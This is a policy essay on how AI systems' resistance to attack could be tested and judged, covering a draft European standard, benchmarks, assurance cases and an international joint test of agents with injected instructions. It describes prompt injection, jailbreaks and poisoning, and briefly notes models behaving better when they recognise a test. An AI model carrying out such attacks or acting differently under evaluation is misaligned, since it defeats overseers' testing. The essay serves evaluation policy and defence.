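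It is unclear whether the draft treats a paying customer who jailbreaks a model as a cybersecurity threat. Its definition of direct prompt injection covers any attacker who gives a system instructions contrary to its intended use, and a customer could be such an attacker. But its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties". A jailbreaking customer or a dishonest hospital employee might be malicious, but neither is clearly a third party.

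### "Objective criteria" and the clause on testing

CEN-CENELEC states in the scope section that the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. The criteria therefore seem to apply to each defence separately. For the tumour program, one goal might be to detect altered scans and another to stop people from copying the model. A program could meet every goal and still be weak overall if its defences fail on the same scans.

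Clause 11 may deal with this, because one of its headings is "Composite and red-team testing". It also covers tests for poisoning, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms, as well as the events in a system's life that should trigger testing. The headings under adversarial testing include identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

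Those assumptions are an important part of a threat model, and requiring vendors to state them would make results easier to compare. But the clause has no heading for the attacker's effort, the number of attempts or the metric. The text under the other headings may cover them, and it may also require adaptive attacks. Judging by the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues, requiring adaptive attacks could affect the results more than anything else in the clause.

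The draft also has no normative references, so it makes no other standard binding. A laboratory could therefore follow it without using the methods in ISO/IEC 24029. If clause 11 doesn't describe the attacks precisely, two laboratories could follow it and still run quite different tests.

The last heading in clause 11, "Acceptance criteria", is the closest the contents list comes to a pass mark. Four other headings start on the same page, so the passage can only be a few paragraphs long, which is too short to set separate limits for medical software, credit scoring and the many other high-risk uses. A single limit would make little sense in a standard that covers every sector, so vendors probably have to set their own criteria and justify them.

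The draft also devotes only about three pages to testing, compared with about four to documentation and twelve to measures. The "objective criteria" are therefore probably steps for a vendor to carry out and record. An inspector could check objectively whether the vendor had followed them, but the resulting program would not necessarily resist attack well.

### Alternative measures and no guarantee

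Under the third of the draft's four guiding principles, a vendor may use alternative measures if a technique is not "reasonably attainable", provided it can justify them in its technical documentation. There is a good case for this flexibility. Noise-based certificates do not apply to text, for example, so requiring them would be useless for a program that reads CVs. A small vendor may also be unable to collect enough scans for the most effective kinds of training.

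The vendor makes the first judgement about what is attainable. Suppose the usual defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, and the vendor finds that it would take six months and reduce accuracy slightly. The vendor could call it unattainable and install a cheap noise filter instead. An inspector might disagree, but "reasonably attainable" is nearly as open to argument as "appropriate", the word in the Act that the standard was supposed to make more definite. It's also unclear whether a vendor that uses an alternative would get the full presumption of conformity.

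Under the fourth principle, the draft does not guarantee protection against every possible attack, and no standard truthfully could. A standard could still require a measured level of protection against a particular attack. Builders find a fire door's 30-minute rating useful even though the door may fail in a fierce enough fire. Similarly, a standard could require that a red team with stated knowledge, time and number of attempts succeed no more than a stated share of the time, without implying anything about stronger attackers.

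### After the enquiry

CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on the draft on 7 May 2026. National standards bodies collected comments until 14 July in Lithuania and 15 July in Germany. The result does not appear to be public. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as under development. The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

A European standard usually has to pass a formal vote after its enquiry. CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that standards for the AI Act would skip this vote if the enquiry was positive. The two bodies would then address any comments in the next version. If a commenter objected that the draft's definition of an adversarial example leaves out heavily cropped images, vendors might still have to work with that definition in the first edition.

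According to the law firm CMS, several members of the committee that writes the standards warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The standards bodies reply that the need is urgent and the measure is temporary. They had reason to hurry because their original deadline of April 2025 had already moved to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU. Attackers can also read the first edition of a security standard, so the outcome will depend on how soon the second edition follows.

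The timeline of a related standard, on quality management under the AI Act, suggests that the January date is realistic. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the enquiry on that standard closed on 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July, a little under six months later. If the cybersecurity standard took the same time, it would be adopted at the start of January 2027.

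After publication, the European Commission will review each standard for compatibility with the Act and then submit it for citation in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. The duties for CV-scoring programs begin on 2 December 2027, so their vendors would have less than eleven months to apply the standard, minus the time the review takes. The vendor of the tumour program would have about eight months more.

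### What the hospital program's maker would have to do

The table below covers a hypothetical case in which the vendor of the tumour program buys the draft and follows all of it. The middle column is based on the headings and the public definitions, and the last column is a judgement about what these would probably leave open.

| Step | What the vendor would do | What it would probably still choose |
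|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Describe how hospitals use the program and what needs protection, such as the training scans and the model | Whether to assume that a radiologist reads every scan |
| Weaknesses and threats | Work out how someone could poison, fool or copy the program | Whether an employee with access to image files is a relevant attacker |
| Risks | Decide which risks matter and which to accept | How many false insurance claims or missed tumours are acceptable |
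| Measures | Find ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack | Which defences to use, and which are "reasonably attainable" |
| Tests | Attack the program and record what the attacker is assumed to know | How far to alter scans, how hard to try and when to stop |
| Acceptance | Compare the results with acceptance criteria | The criteria |
| Documentation | Record the analysis and tests, and write instructions for use | How much detail about the tests to give the hospital |

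The draft demands much more than the 2020 assessment list did. The vendor in the earlier example could answer that list truthfully after an afternoon's meeting. Under the draft, it would have to connect each threat to a weakness and a measure, run tests, and keep a record that an inspector could examine. If the record showed that the vendor had tested only faint noise, the inspector could ask why it had ignored cropped or rotated scans.

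The choices in the last column could still decide whether a program passes. In the earlier laboratory example, 70% of scans survived a weak attack and 48% survived a stronger one. Suppose two vendors sell identical programs and each sets an acceptance criterion of 60%. One assumes that attackers can only submit scans and see the answers, so it uses the weak attack and passes. The other assumes that attackers may have a copy of the model, so it uses the stronger attack and fails. The second vendor has learned more about its program, but it has to delay its launch or lower its criterion.

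The vendor would also need other standards. The simplest protection against a dishonest employee is to restrict who can open the image files and to log every change. CEN-CENELEC treats such measures as conventional cybersecurity, and the draft covers them only in an annex of recommended organisational controls. The draft also doesn't contain a full system for managing risk. A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in the same month.

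Another document may cover the number of tumours the program misses in ordinary use. Portail Qualité lists a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, such as the tumour program. Stronger adversarial training could make the cybersecurity standard easier for the vendor to meet and the accuracy standard harder. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned report on how the standards relate to each other, but that report will contain neither guidance nor requirements. Unless one of the standards addresses the conflict directly, the vendor will have to decide how many extra missed tumours to accept in return for a program that is harder to fool.

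## Three ways to decide what is good enough

The draft European standard would probably let the vendor of the tumour program set its own acceptance criteria. An inspector who thought them too lenient would need some basis for objecting. Regulators could set one threshold for every system, require tests chosen for each kind of use, or ask vendors to defend their systems with a structured argument.

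### One number for every system

With a single pass mark, vendors know in advance what they have to achieve, buyers can compare products, and inspectors don't have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, made an early attempt to turn the AI Act into scores that could support such a mark. They searched the Act for requirements that apply to large language models, matched them to existing benchmarks where they could, and tested 12 models. Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1. They took an unweighted average of the scores because the Act doesn't rank its requirements by importance.

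The test of resilience to attack used hand-written prompts. Some were designed to make a model abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions, and others tested whether it follows a rule in 14 scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.27 for Mistral-7B to 0.80 for Claude 3 Opus.

Models with the same average score can differ widely in how well they resist attack. Three models tied on an overall score of 0.68, but their scores for resisting attack were 0.27, 0.47 and 0.56. A separate pass mark for each requirement would avoid this problem, but some of the benchmarks are too weak to support one. For example, all 12 models got full marks for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them.

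Guldimann and colleagues also say that they cannot use their scores to judge compliance until official standards exist, so COMPL-AI has no pass mark. The scores can still help someone choose between models, such as a firm picking one for its e-mail assistant. LatticeFlow AI, a company that helped develop the suite, later used it to test two small DeepSeek models built on models from Meta and Alibaba. They ranked lowest on its leaderboard for cybersecurity.

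One objection to a fixed number is that developers will train their models to pass the test. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, observes that developers often aim at known evaluations even when the questions have not leaked into the training data. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring what matters once it becomes a target. A legal pass mark would strengthen this incentive, since failing could keep a product off the market. COMPL-AI is open source, so a developer could train a model to resist its prompts but few other attacks.

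This is less of a problem if the test searches for anything that defeats the model within stated limits, because training a model to pass it is much the same as making it resilient within those limits. Developers train the better image classifiers in roughly this way, and the 2018 model on RobustBench has kept its score for years. The limits still matter, because a model trained to withstand faint noise may fail on a rotated scan.

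The other objection is that no single number suits every use. Manheim notes that whether a score of 90% is excellent or just good depends on the context. A tumour program and an e-mail assistant have no natural metric in common. Even if both were measured by attack success rate, 2% might be tolerable for the tumour program if a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but not for an e-mail assistant that strangers can attack thousands of times.

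A supporter of fixed numbers could accept this and propose a lenient minimum for each broad type of system, with stricter limits for particular uses. This minimum would at least exclude products with almost no protection, like the published defences that scored close to zero on RobustBench. But it would have to be low enough for the least demanding use, and some vendors would probably do only enough to meet it.

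### A test chosen for the use

Tamponi and colleagues want the test to depend on the system. They identify three things that determine what has to stay stable and which changes the system must withstand:

- **The use** affects which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should exclude some harmless ones sooner than let a harmful one through, while a program that looks for shoplifters may raise false alarms if it catches most thieves.
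- **The data** affect which changes are possible. Testers can add noise or blur to images, but text calls for typing errors, swapped words or changes of style.
- **The model** has weaknesses that depend on its design and on how the developer trained it.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images, one for kidney cancer in tissue slides and the other for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Both studies measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy images before and after some change. The kidney researchers used six kinds of attack at three strengths each and also reported attack success rates. The tuberculosis researchers used no attacks, but trained their network on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues say the tests differ because tampering is a plausible risk in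 digital pathology, while the X-ray network mainly has to work on a new population.

The comparison also illustrates the main objection, that the provider regains discretion. People can commit insurance fraud with altered chest X-rays too, but the vendor of the tumour program could decide that its main problem was unfamiliar hospitals, test the program on scans from those hospitals, and never test it on altered ones. An inspector would then have to argue again about what was appropriate.

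Tamponi and colleagues try to limit this discretion with layers of standards. General standards would fix the terms and principles for all AI systems. Standards for particular domains would sit under these and list the changes that systems in each domain may face, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also run a shared repository of recommended tests and their known limitations.

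Providers could propose new methods for the repository and report how existing ones had worked. Their proposals would have no official status until the standards bodies adopted them. Tamponi and colleagues expect this process to be faster than revising a standard, which matters because a benchmark can become obsolete within months. The repository would also cover sandboxes, which are controlled settings where a national authority supervises providers as they try out a system under realistic conditions.

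It is unclear whether European standards will become this specific. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission asked the standards bodies for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. But the Commission's research centre wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. It also expects these requirements to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

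A standard for scan-reading programs could remove much of the vendor's discretion by requiring every program to be tested against an attacker who can alter image files. Under the proposal, though, providers would still choose from a range of options, and Tamponi and colleagues leave the thresholds to future guidance. Vendors would also have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so the standards bodies would need staff with the time and skill to find weaknesses in each proposed test. A single general cybersecurity standard is already late, so it seems sensible to start with a few uses where a successful attack would do serious harm.

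### An argument with evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as resilience to attack. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists counter-claims, which are reasons a claim might be false.

Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, adapt the method to language models. They assume that some attacks will succeed, so the case has to cover what happens after one does. The developer can put defences in five places: the interface where users type, a filter on what they send, the model itself, a filter on its output, and safeguards for whoever uses the output. The developer also has to keep the case up to date by recording new attacks and withdrawing claims that no longer hold.

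The paper sketches one assurance case for a model that translates computer code and another for a model that handles ordinary language. The first is easier to support because developers can run the translated code and check that it still does the same job. The second relies more on filters that look for suspicious or improbable text. Both contain counter-claims that nobody has fully answered. The sketches illustrate the method, but the paper does not measure whether systems with an assurance case resist attack any better.

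A short case for the e-mail assistant might begin with the claim that a stranger who can send the firm any text is unlikely to obtain the contents of more than one confidential document. This claim and the rest of the case are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few malicious messages work | Testers who knew the defences sent 3,000 messages, and 6 caused a leak | An attacker can send many more | The firm blocks suspicious senders, but they can change addresses |
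| The assistant cannot attach confidential files | Its permissions, and failed attempts to get around them | It could copy a confidential passage into a reply | An alarm compares outgoing text with the archive |
| The alarm shuts the assistant down after a leak | Testers staged 50 leaks, and the alarm caught 46 | An attacker could disguise the text | None yet |
| The evidence is current | The firm repeats the tests whenever the model changes | The developer could change the model without notice | The contract requires notice |

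The first claim is weak by itself. If each message had an independent 0.2% chance of success, someone who sent 1,000 would have an 86% chance of at least one leak. The main claim therefore depends mostly on the alarm. If the alarm has a 92% chance of catching each leak, only 8% of attackers who obtain one document will have a chance to obtain another. The firm still has to decide whether 8% is acceptable, but it can base that decision on what its documents are worth, which would be hard to do with a benchmark score.

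However, a persuasive case can rest on weak tests. Suppose that in all 50 staged leaks, the testers had the assistant copy contracts word for word. An attacker who asked for a summary in French might get past the alarm every time. The main claim would then be false, but the table would look the same. The firm also chooses which counter-claims to include, and it has little incentive to look for one that would delay the launch.

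The table helps a sceptical reader question the case. She can see that the whole case depends on the alarm, notice that one counter-claim has no answer, and ask how the testers staged the leaks. The case would deserve more trust if someone outside the firm wrote the counter-claims and designed the tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for a different risk, that models will secretly work against their developers. The developer makes claims about safety, and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them.

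### How other fields grade resistance

Makers of safes also face intelligent opponents, and have long used graded tests. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), known as UL 687, sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TRTL-30. "TL" means the safe resists tools, and "TR" means it also resists torches. The number is the length of the attack in minutes. In the basic classes, testers attack only the door and front face, while the suffix "X6" means they also attack the body. An earlier bulletin, UL (2009), lists a class, TXTL-60X6, that adds explosives.

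According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while tools are touching the safe. Dean Safe, another retailer, adds that it stops if a drill bit breaks, so a real burglary would take longer than the rating suggests. Testers use tools including lock picks, carbide drills and power saws. The class thus gives a buyer most of a threat model in a few characters: the attacker's tools, the time available and the surfaces within reach.

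Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, grades attackers in more detail. Evaluators use its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) to score the "attack potential" an attack would require. The score reflects the time, skill, equipment and knowledge of the product that the attacker needs. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators need not test for weaknesses that only an attacker above the stated level could exploit, so a product can pass with known limits. The EU based its first cybersecurity certification scheme on Common Criteria, so some European assessors already use such grades.

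Another European standard, EN 17640, covers how much effort evaluators spend. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), it defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that everyone knows in advance how long an evaluation will take. Manufacturers can use it to assess their own products or prepare for an outside evaluation. The public headings of the draft AI standard list no such limit on effort, and adopting one would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

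### When an attack can be copied

A safe's rating is useful partly because burglars have to repeat the work for every safe. Opening 500 safes rated at 30 minutes would take at least 250 hours. Suppose someone needs 200 hours to find an attack on the tumour program, and the attack then works in every hospital that uses it. Attacking one hospital would take 400 times as long as opening one safe, but for 500 targets the total times would be similar, and for 5,000 the safes would take more than twelve times as long.

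| What makes a grade useful | Safe | Tumour program | E-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers must repeat the work for each target | Yes | Only if each scan needs its own alteration | Only if other firms' assistants are different enough |
| Attackers risk being noticed while they work | Yes | Not if they have a copy of the model | Less if they can practise on an assistant of their own |
| Attack methods change slowly | Mostly | No | No |
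| The product stays the same | Usually for years | Until the vendor retrains it | Until the developer replaces the model |

Copied attacks also affect ordinary software, and Common Criteria can handle them. But a software vendor can often stop a copied attack by fixing the faulty line of code, whereas a model retrained against one attack may still be vulnerable to a slight variation of it.

When researchers replayed attacks from the public competition on other models, some worked on most of them and some on none. Testers could therefore report both the effort needed to find an attack and the effort needed to reuse it on a new target. If a tumour program took 200 hours to fool once and another 50 for each new patient, it would be a poor target for fraud. The 200 hours would offer much less protection if the attacker found one pattern that worked on every scan.

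Any grade would also need an expiry date. Under Scheme Note 22, a modest precedent, evaluators should repeat their search for publicly known weaknesses if 30 days or more pass before their final report. Testers of an AI model would have to try any new attacks as well as search the literature for them.

With those changes, a grade based on effort seems a better basis for a pass mark than a success rate alone. A regulator could require scan-reading programs to withstand a skilled insider for two weeks, and set a different level for programs that score CVs. Someone would still have to justify the two weeks, but hospitals and insurers could discuss that figure without understanding machine learning.

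### Who should judge?

A public test with a fixed pass mark is the easiest to leave to the vendor, because anyone with access to the model can repeat it. An assurance case is the hardest, because its value depends on how determined someone is to find flaws in it.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system either assesses the system itself ("internal control") or uses a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's duties into checks that could support either route. The only check they list for robustness to attacks is whether the provider has carried out adversarial testing, though they do not claim that their list is complete. A notified body that did only this would learn little more than the 2020 assessment list covered,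 so an independent assessor is of limited use without a standard for judging the test results.

The usual objection to self-assessment is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury said at a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). She thought this could bias the results and make them harder to generalise. Many speakers wanted legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems, like the partial protection software security researchers already have.

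In September 2026 the discussion moved on to how much access outsiders should have. Several leading AI companies said they would embed evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

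Access also matters for resilience because an evaluator who can read a filter's code and logs can design much stronger adaptive attacks than a customer can.

Evaluators need enough time with a model for access to be useful. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but received four, and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A resilience test that takes five people a month would not fit into four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for legal requirements.

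Evaluators also need to be independent enough to report bad news. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should control what they publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, may not meet these conditions. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies, and that neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release. Nonprofits have weaker ties of the same kind. The nonprofit evaluator METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies.

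A strict ban on ties could exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. Disclosure is less restrictive, but buyers would have to guess how much a conflict affected the result. The ban on payment for favourable findings also leaves a loophole, because a vendor could try several laboratories and publish only the best result. If a weak program has a 20% chance of passing at any one laboratory, trying five raises its chance of at least one pass to 67%, assuming the results are independent. Closing the loophole would require vendors to disclose every evaluation they commissioned.

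Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously, and recommends standard rules on access. If the e-mail assistant's model noticed something artificial about the testers' messages, it might ignore instructions that it would follow in real mail. An embedded evaluator could make the messages more realistic by studying real mail, if the firm's customers agreed.

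GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. The assessments would start with how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. These are sensible priorities for the developers' own risks, but a firm might learn little from the reports about how easily a stranger could redirect its assistant. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

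The vendor of the tumour program is unlikely to host embedded evaluators. More realistically, a notified body, or a laboratory working for it, would have full knowledge of the defences and a fixed number of weeks to break them. The vendor would have to pay for those weeks, so the authorities would need to set a minimum duration to stop laboratories from competing to offer the shortest test.

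## International cooperation on terms, tests and standards

If a French laboratory spends four weeks attacking the tumour program, a Japanese hospital thinking of buying the program would rather rely on the French results than pay for another four weeks of testing. This is reasonable only if the laboratory and the Japanese authorities define terms such as "poisoning" the same way, accept the same test method, and have reason to trust each other's testers.

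International cooperation can produce common terms and test methods, joint tests, and mutual recognition. In a joint test, institutes from several countries test the same systems together. Under mutual recognition, countries accept results from one another's laboratories. Much of the work on testing takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government institutes and offices.

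| What cooperation can produce | Who works on it | Progress on resilience to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | OECD, ISO and IEC, NIST, cybersecurity agencies | Broad agreement on the main attacks, with some differences in definitions |
| Common test methods | ISO and IEC, European standards bodies, the Network | Shared advice on testing what models can do, but not on attacking them |
| Joint tests | The Network, and the UK and US institutes | A few tests that included injected instructions |
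| Mutual recognition | Common Criteria members, for ordinary IT products | No known arrangement for AI |

### The bodies involved

The OECD and the G7 mainly supply shared principles and definitions. The OECD also runs a reporting framework, launched in February 2025, in which companies describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct. Readers can use these reports to compare companies' security practices, but not how often attacks on their models succeed.

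Cybersecurity agencies give more practical advice. In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led joint guidelines on developing AI systems securely. Agencies from 18 countries, including Chile and Nigeria but not China or India, endorsed them. The guidelines mention prompt injection and data poisoning, and advise developers to release a system only after a suitable security evaluation, such as red-teaming. Smaller groups of agencies issued guidance in 2024 on deploying AI systems and in 2025 on protecting those systems' data. Following all this advice would not necessarily show a vendor how its system compares with a competitor's.

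SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is made up of national standards bodies. It wrote the series on the robustness of neural networks, and a sister committee on information security is responsible for the guidance on threats to AI. These committees have probably done the most to align terms, since the European drafters adapted some of their definitions.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* dates the Network to November 2024 and lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The new name reflects a focus on the science of measurement. The Network cannot impose rules, so its influence depends on whether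 testers and regulators choose to use its work.

Some countries also cooperate in pairs. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to develop tests of advanced models together. Their institutes later designed the attacks that raised the success rate against one AI agent from 11% to 81%. That work came closer to a serious test of adversarial resilience than anything the ten members have published together.

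### A joint test of AI agents

The Network's largest published test was of AI agents. It followed two earlier exercises, one of which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The European Commission notes that the Network published the agent results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

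*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant, although some of the testing software came from the US institute. Singapore led one strand, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The UK led the other, which tested how well agents could hack.

For the Singapore-led strand, the participants collected 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also had to translate parts of the simulated tools that the agents used, such as programs for reading files. The tasks covered three situations:

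- A user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history.
- A user makes an ordinary request, but the material the agent reads contains a malicious instruction.
- A user makes an ordinary request that the agent could easily carry out unsafely, for example by posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password.

The e-mail assistant would face the second situation whenever a stranger wrote to the firm. The third involves no attacker, so it does not test adversarial resilience under the definitions used here.

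Two models acted as agents, and two others graded them. Seah and colleagues do not name any of the four. Human annotators also graded each agent's whole record of actions, because an agent can behave dangerously before giving a harmless answer.

| Result | Range across the nine languages | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed by Model A (larger, closed) | 33% to 57% | 46% |
| Tasks passed by Model B (smaller, open) | 14% to 35% | 23% |
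| Disagreement between Model C, a grader, and the human annotators | 15% to 36% | Not given |
| Disagreement between Model D, a grader, and the human annotators | 23% to 41% | Not given |

Model B's 77% failure rate covers more than successful attacks. An agent also failed if it refused the user's ordinary request or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. About 30% of the ordinary tasks in English were not carried out. The pass rate therefore reflects both resilience and competence, and a buyer would need a separate figure for each.

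The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the agents attempted each task only once in each language. Only 38 of the tasks came from the two benchmarks designed for injected instructions, and the margin for those would be about 16 points. The attacks were a fixed set that nobody adapted to the models. Some were unconvincing, since agents sometimes copied an injected instruction as if it were ordinary text.

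The Farsi results show how easily a common test could record a model's weakness in a language as resilience if it counted only successful attacks. Both models passed fewer tasks in Farsi than in English overall, but both did better in Farsi when the user's request was ordinary, including when someone had planted an instruction. The Canadian institute, which analysed these results, suspects that the models were worse at following injected instructions in Farsi. It saw many more failed attempts to use tools in that language, and expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

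The grading models were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classified the request as harmless. The graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so two countries using the same grader could get results that are not comparable.

Cooperation helped expose flaws in the method. The French institute noticed that the grading instructions required the model to identify which of the three situations it was looking at, although the testers already knew. It wrote and tested a version without this step. Native speakers found faults in translations, and the Korean institute checked how results varied with model size. Larger models generally passed more tasks, with one exception that may have been a grading error.

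### Lessons from the hacking strand

The UK-led strand measured how well models can carry out attacks, not how well they resist them. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office had two open models attempt 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, usually ten times each, while varying settings such as the instructions and tools. Most of these changes made little difference to the results, and the choice of benchmark mattered more than anything else they examined.

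Results also varied between repeated attempts. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so for 57%. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This way of scoring also suits tests of resilience.

The test environment was faulty in places. A search for error messages found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

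In a test of hacking ability, a fault such as a missing file makes a model look less capable than it is. The same fault makes an agent look safer than it is in a test of resilience, because an agent that tries to leak the file cannot find it. A laboratory testing the e-mail assistant should therefore check that each attack could have worked before it counts a failed attack as evidence of resilience.

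The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise as a way to improve testing methods, not to rank models. It was useful for that purpose, because a country starting its own tests could avoid several of these mistakes. However, it did not produce a method that two laboratories could use to decide whether an agent resists attack well enough.

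### What the Network agreed in 2026

After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Few experts would object to these points, but a developer that followed them could not report an attack success rate without explaining how it was measured and how uncertain it is.

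The questions the members left open matter more for resilience. One is whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning theories of how what they measure could lead to real harm. A resilience test already needs a similar theory, called a threat model. The members also hadn't settled how to test whole systems rather than just models, or agreed on how much evaluators should disclose.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Best Practice*, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. It mostly covers tests of what a model can do, such as answering science questions.

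The advice includes keeping the questions used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final result. A suggested starting point is to explore with two to five questions, use 70% to 80% for tuning and keep 20% to 30% for the final test. Evaluators should also compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample, keep full logs, and record whether the model's safeguards were on.

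The document excludes several kinds of evaluation, including tests of agents, "safeguard or 'red-team testing'", and even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results. An evaluator could therefore follow the whole document without running any attacks, and would get no help in judging whether an 8% attack success rate was acceptable.

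### Why the guidance omits red-teaming

The Network says it concentrates on automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first, and that it may cover the omitted areas later. This reason explains why the document is not about teams of human attackers, but not why it excludes refusal tests that software can run.

One possible reason is that red-teaming is harder to set out as a procedure. Evaluators can follow written steps to run a list of science questions, but a good adaptive attack depends on noticing how a particular defence works. A guide could still require evaluators to report their time, knowledge and number of attempts, so this difficulty doesn't justify leaving out red-teaming altogether.

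Secrecy may also be part of the reason. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's argument that evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold some sensitive details, including what they learn about jailbreaks. This is a good reason not to publish a list of working jailbreaks, but a weaker one for omitting general advice, much of which researchers have already published.

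A third explanation, which no member has given, is that countries disagree about what models should refuse. Members can agree on the correct answer to a chemistry question, but a refusal test requires them to decide which requests are harmful, and governments with different speech laws may not want to do this together. If that was the obstacle, the Network could start with tests of injected instructions, since governments are likely to agree that a stranger should not be able to make a firm's assistant forward the firm's confidential mail.

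Parts of the existing document would apply to such work. Keeping tuning questions separate from final questions would prevent testers from reporting an attack's success only on the tasks they had used to develop it. Under the document, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but may have to obtain them differently for different models. Laboratories could similarly agree on what counts as a successful attack and how long an attacker may spend, then design different attacks for different defences.

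After Seoul, the members planned to work on further guidance, particularly on agents. Agents act on material written by strangers, so it would be hard to write a useful guide to testing them without covering prompt injection.

### Accepting another country's results

Ordinary IT security offers a precedent for mutual recognition. Under an international arrangement, about 30 countries accept one another's Common Criteria certificates. The arrangement generally covers only the lower levels of assurance, or products evaluated against a specification that the members developed together. After decades of cooperation, most countries still do not automatically accept foreign certificates for the most demanding evaluations.

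AI systems would be harder to include in the Common Criteria arrangement. Its member countries share a detailed evaluation method, but laboratories that test AI have not yet agreed on how strong their attacks should be.

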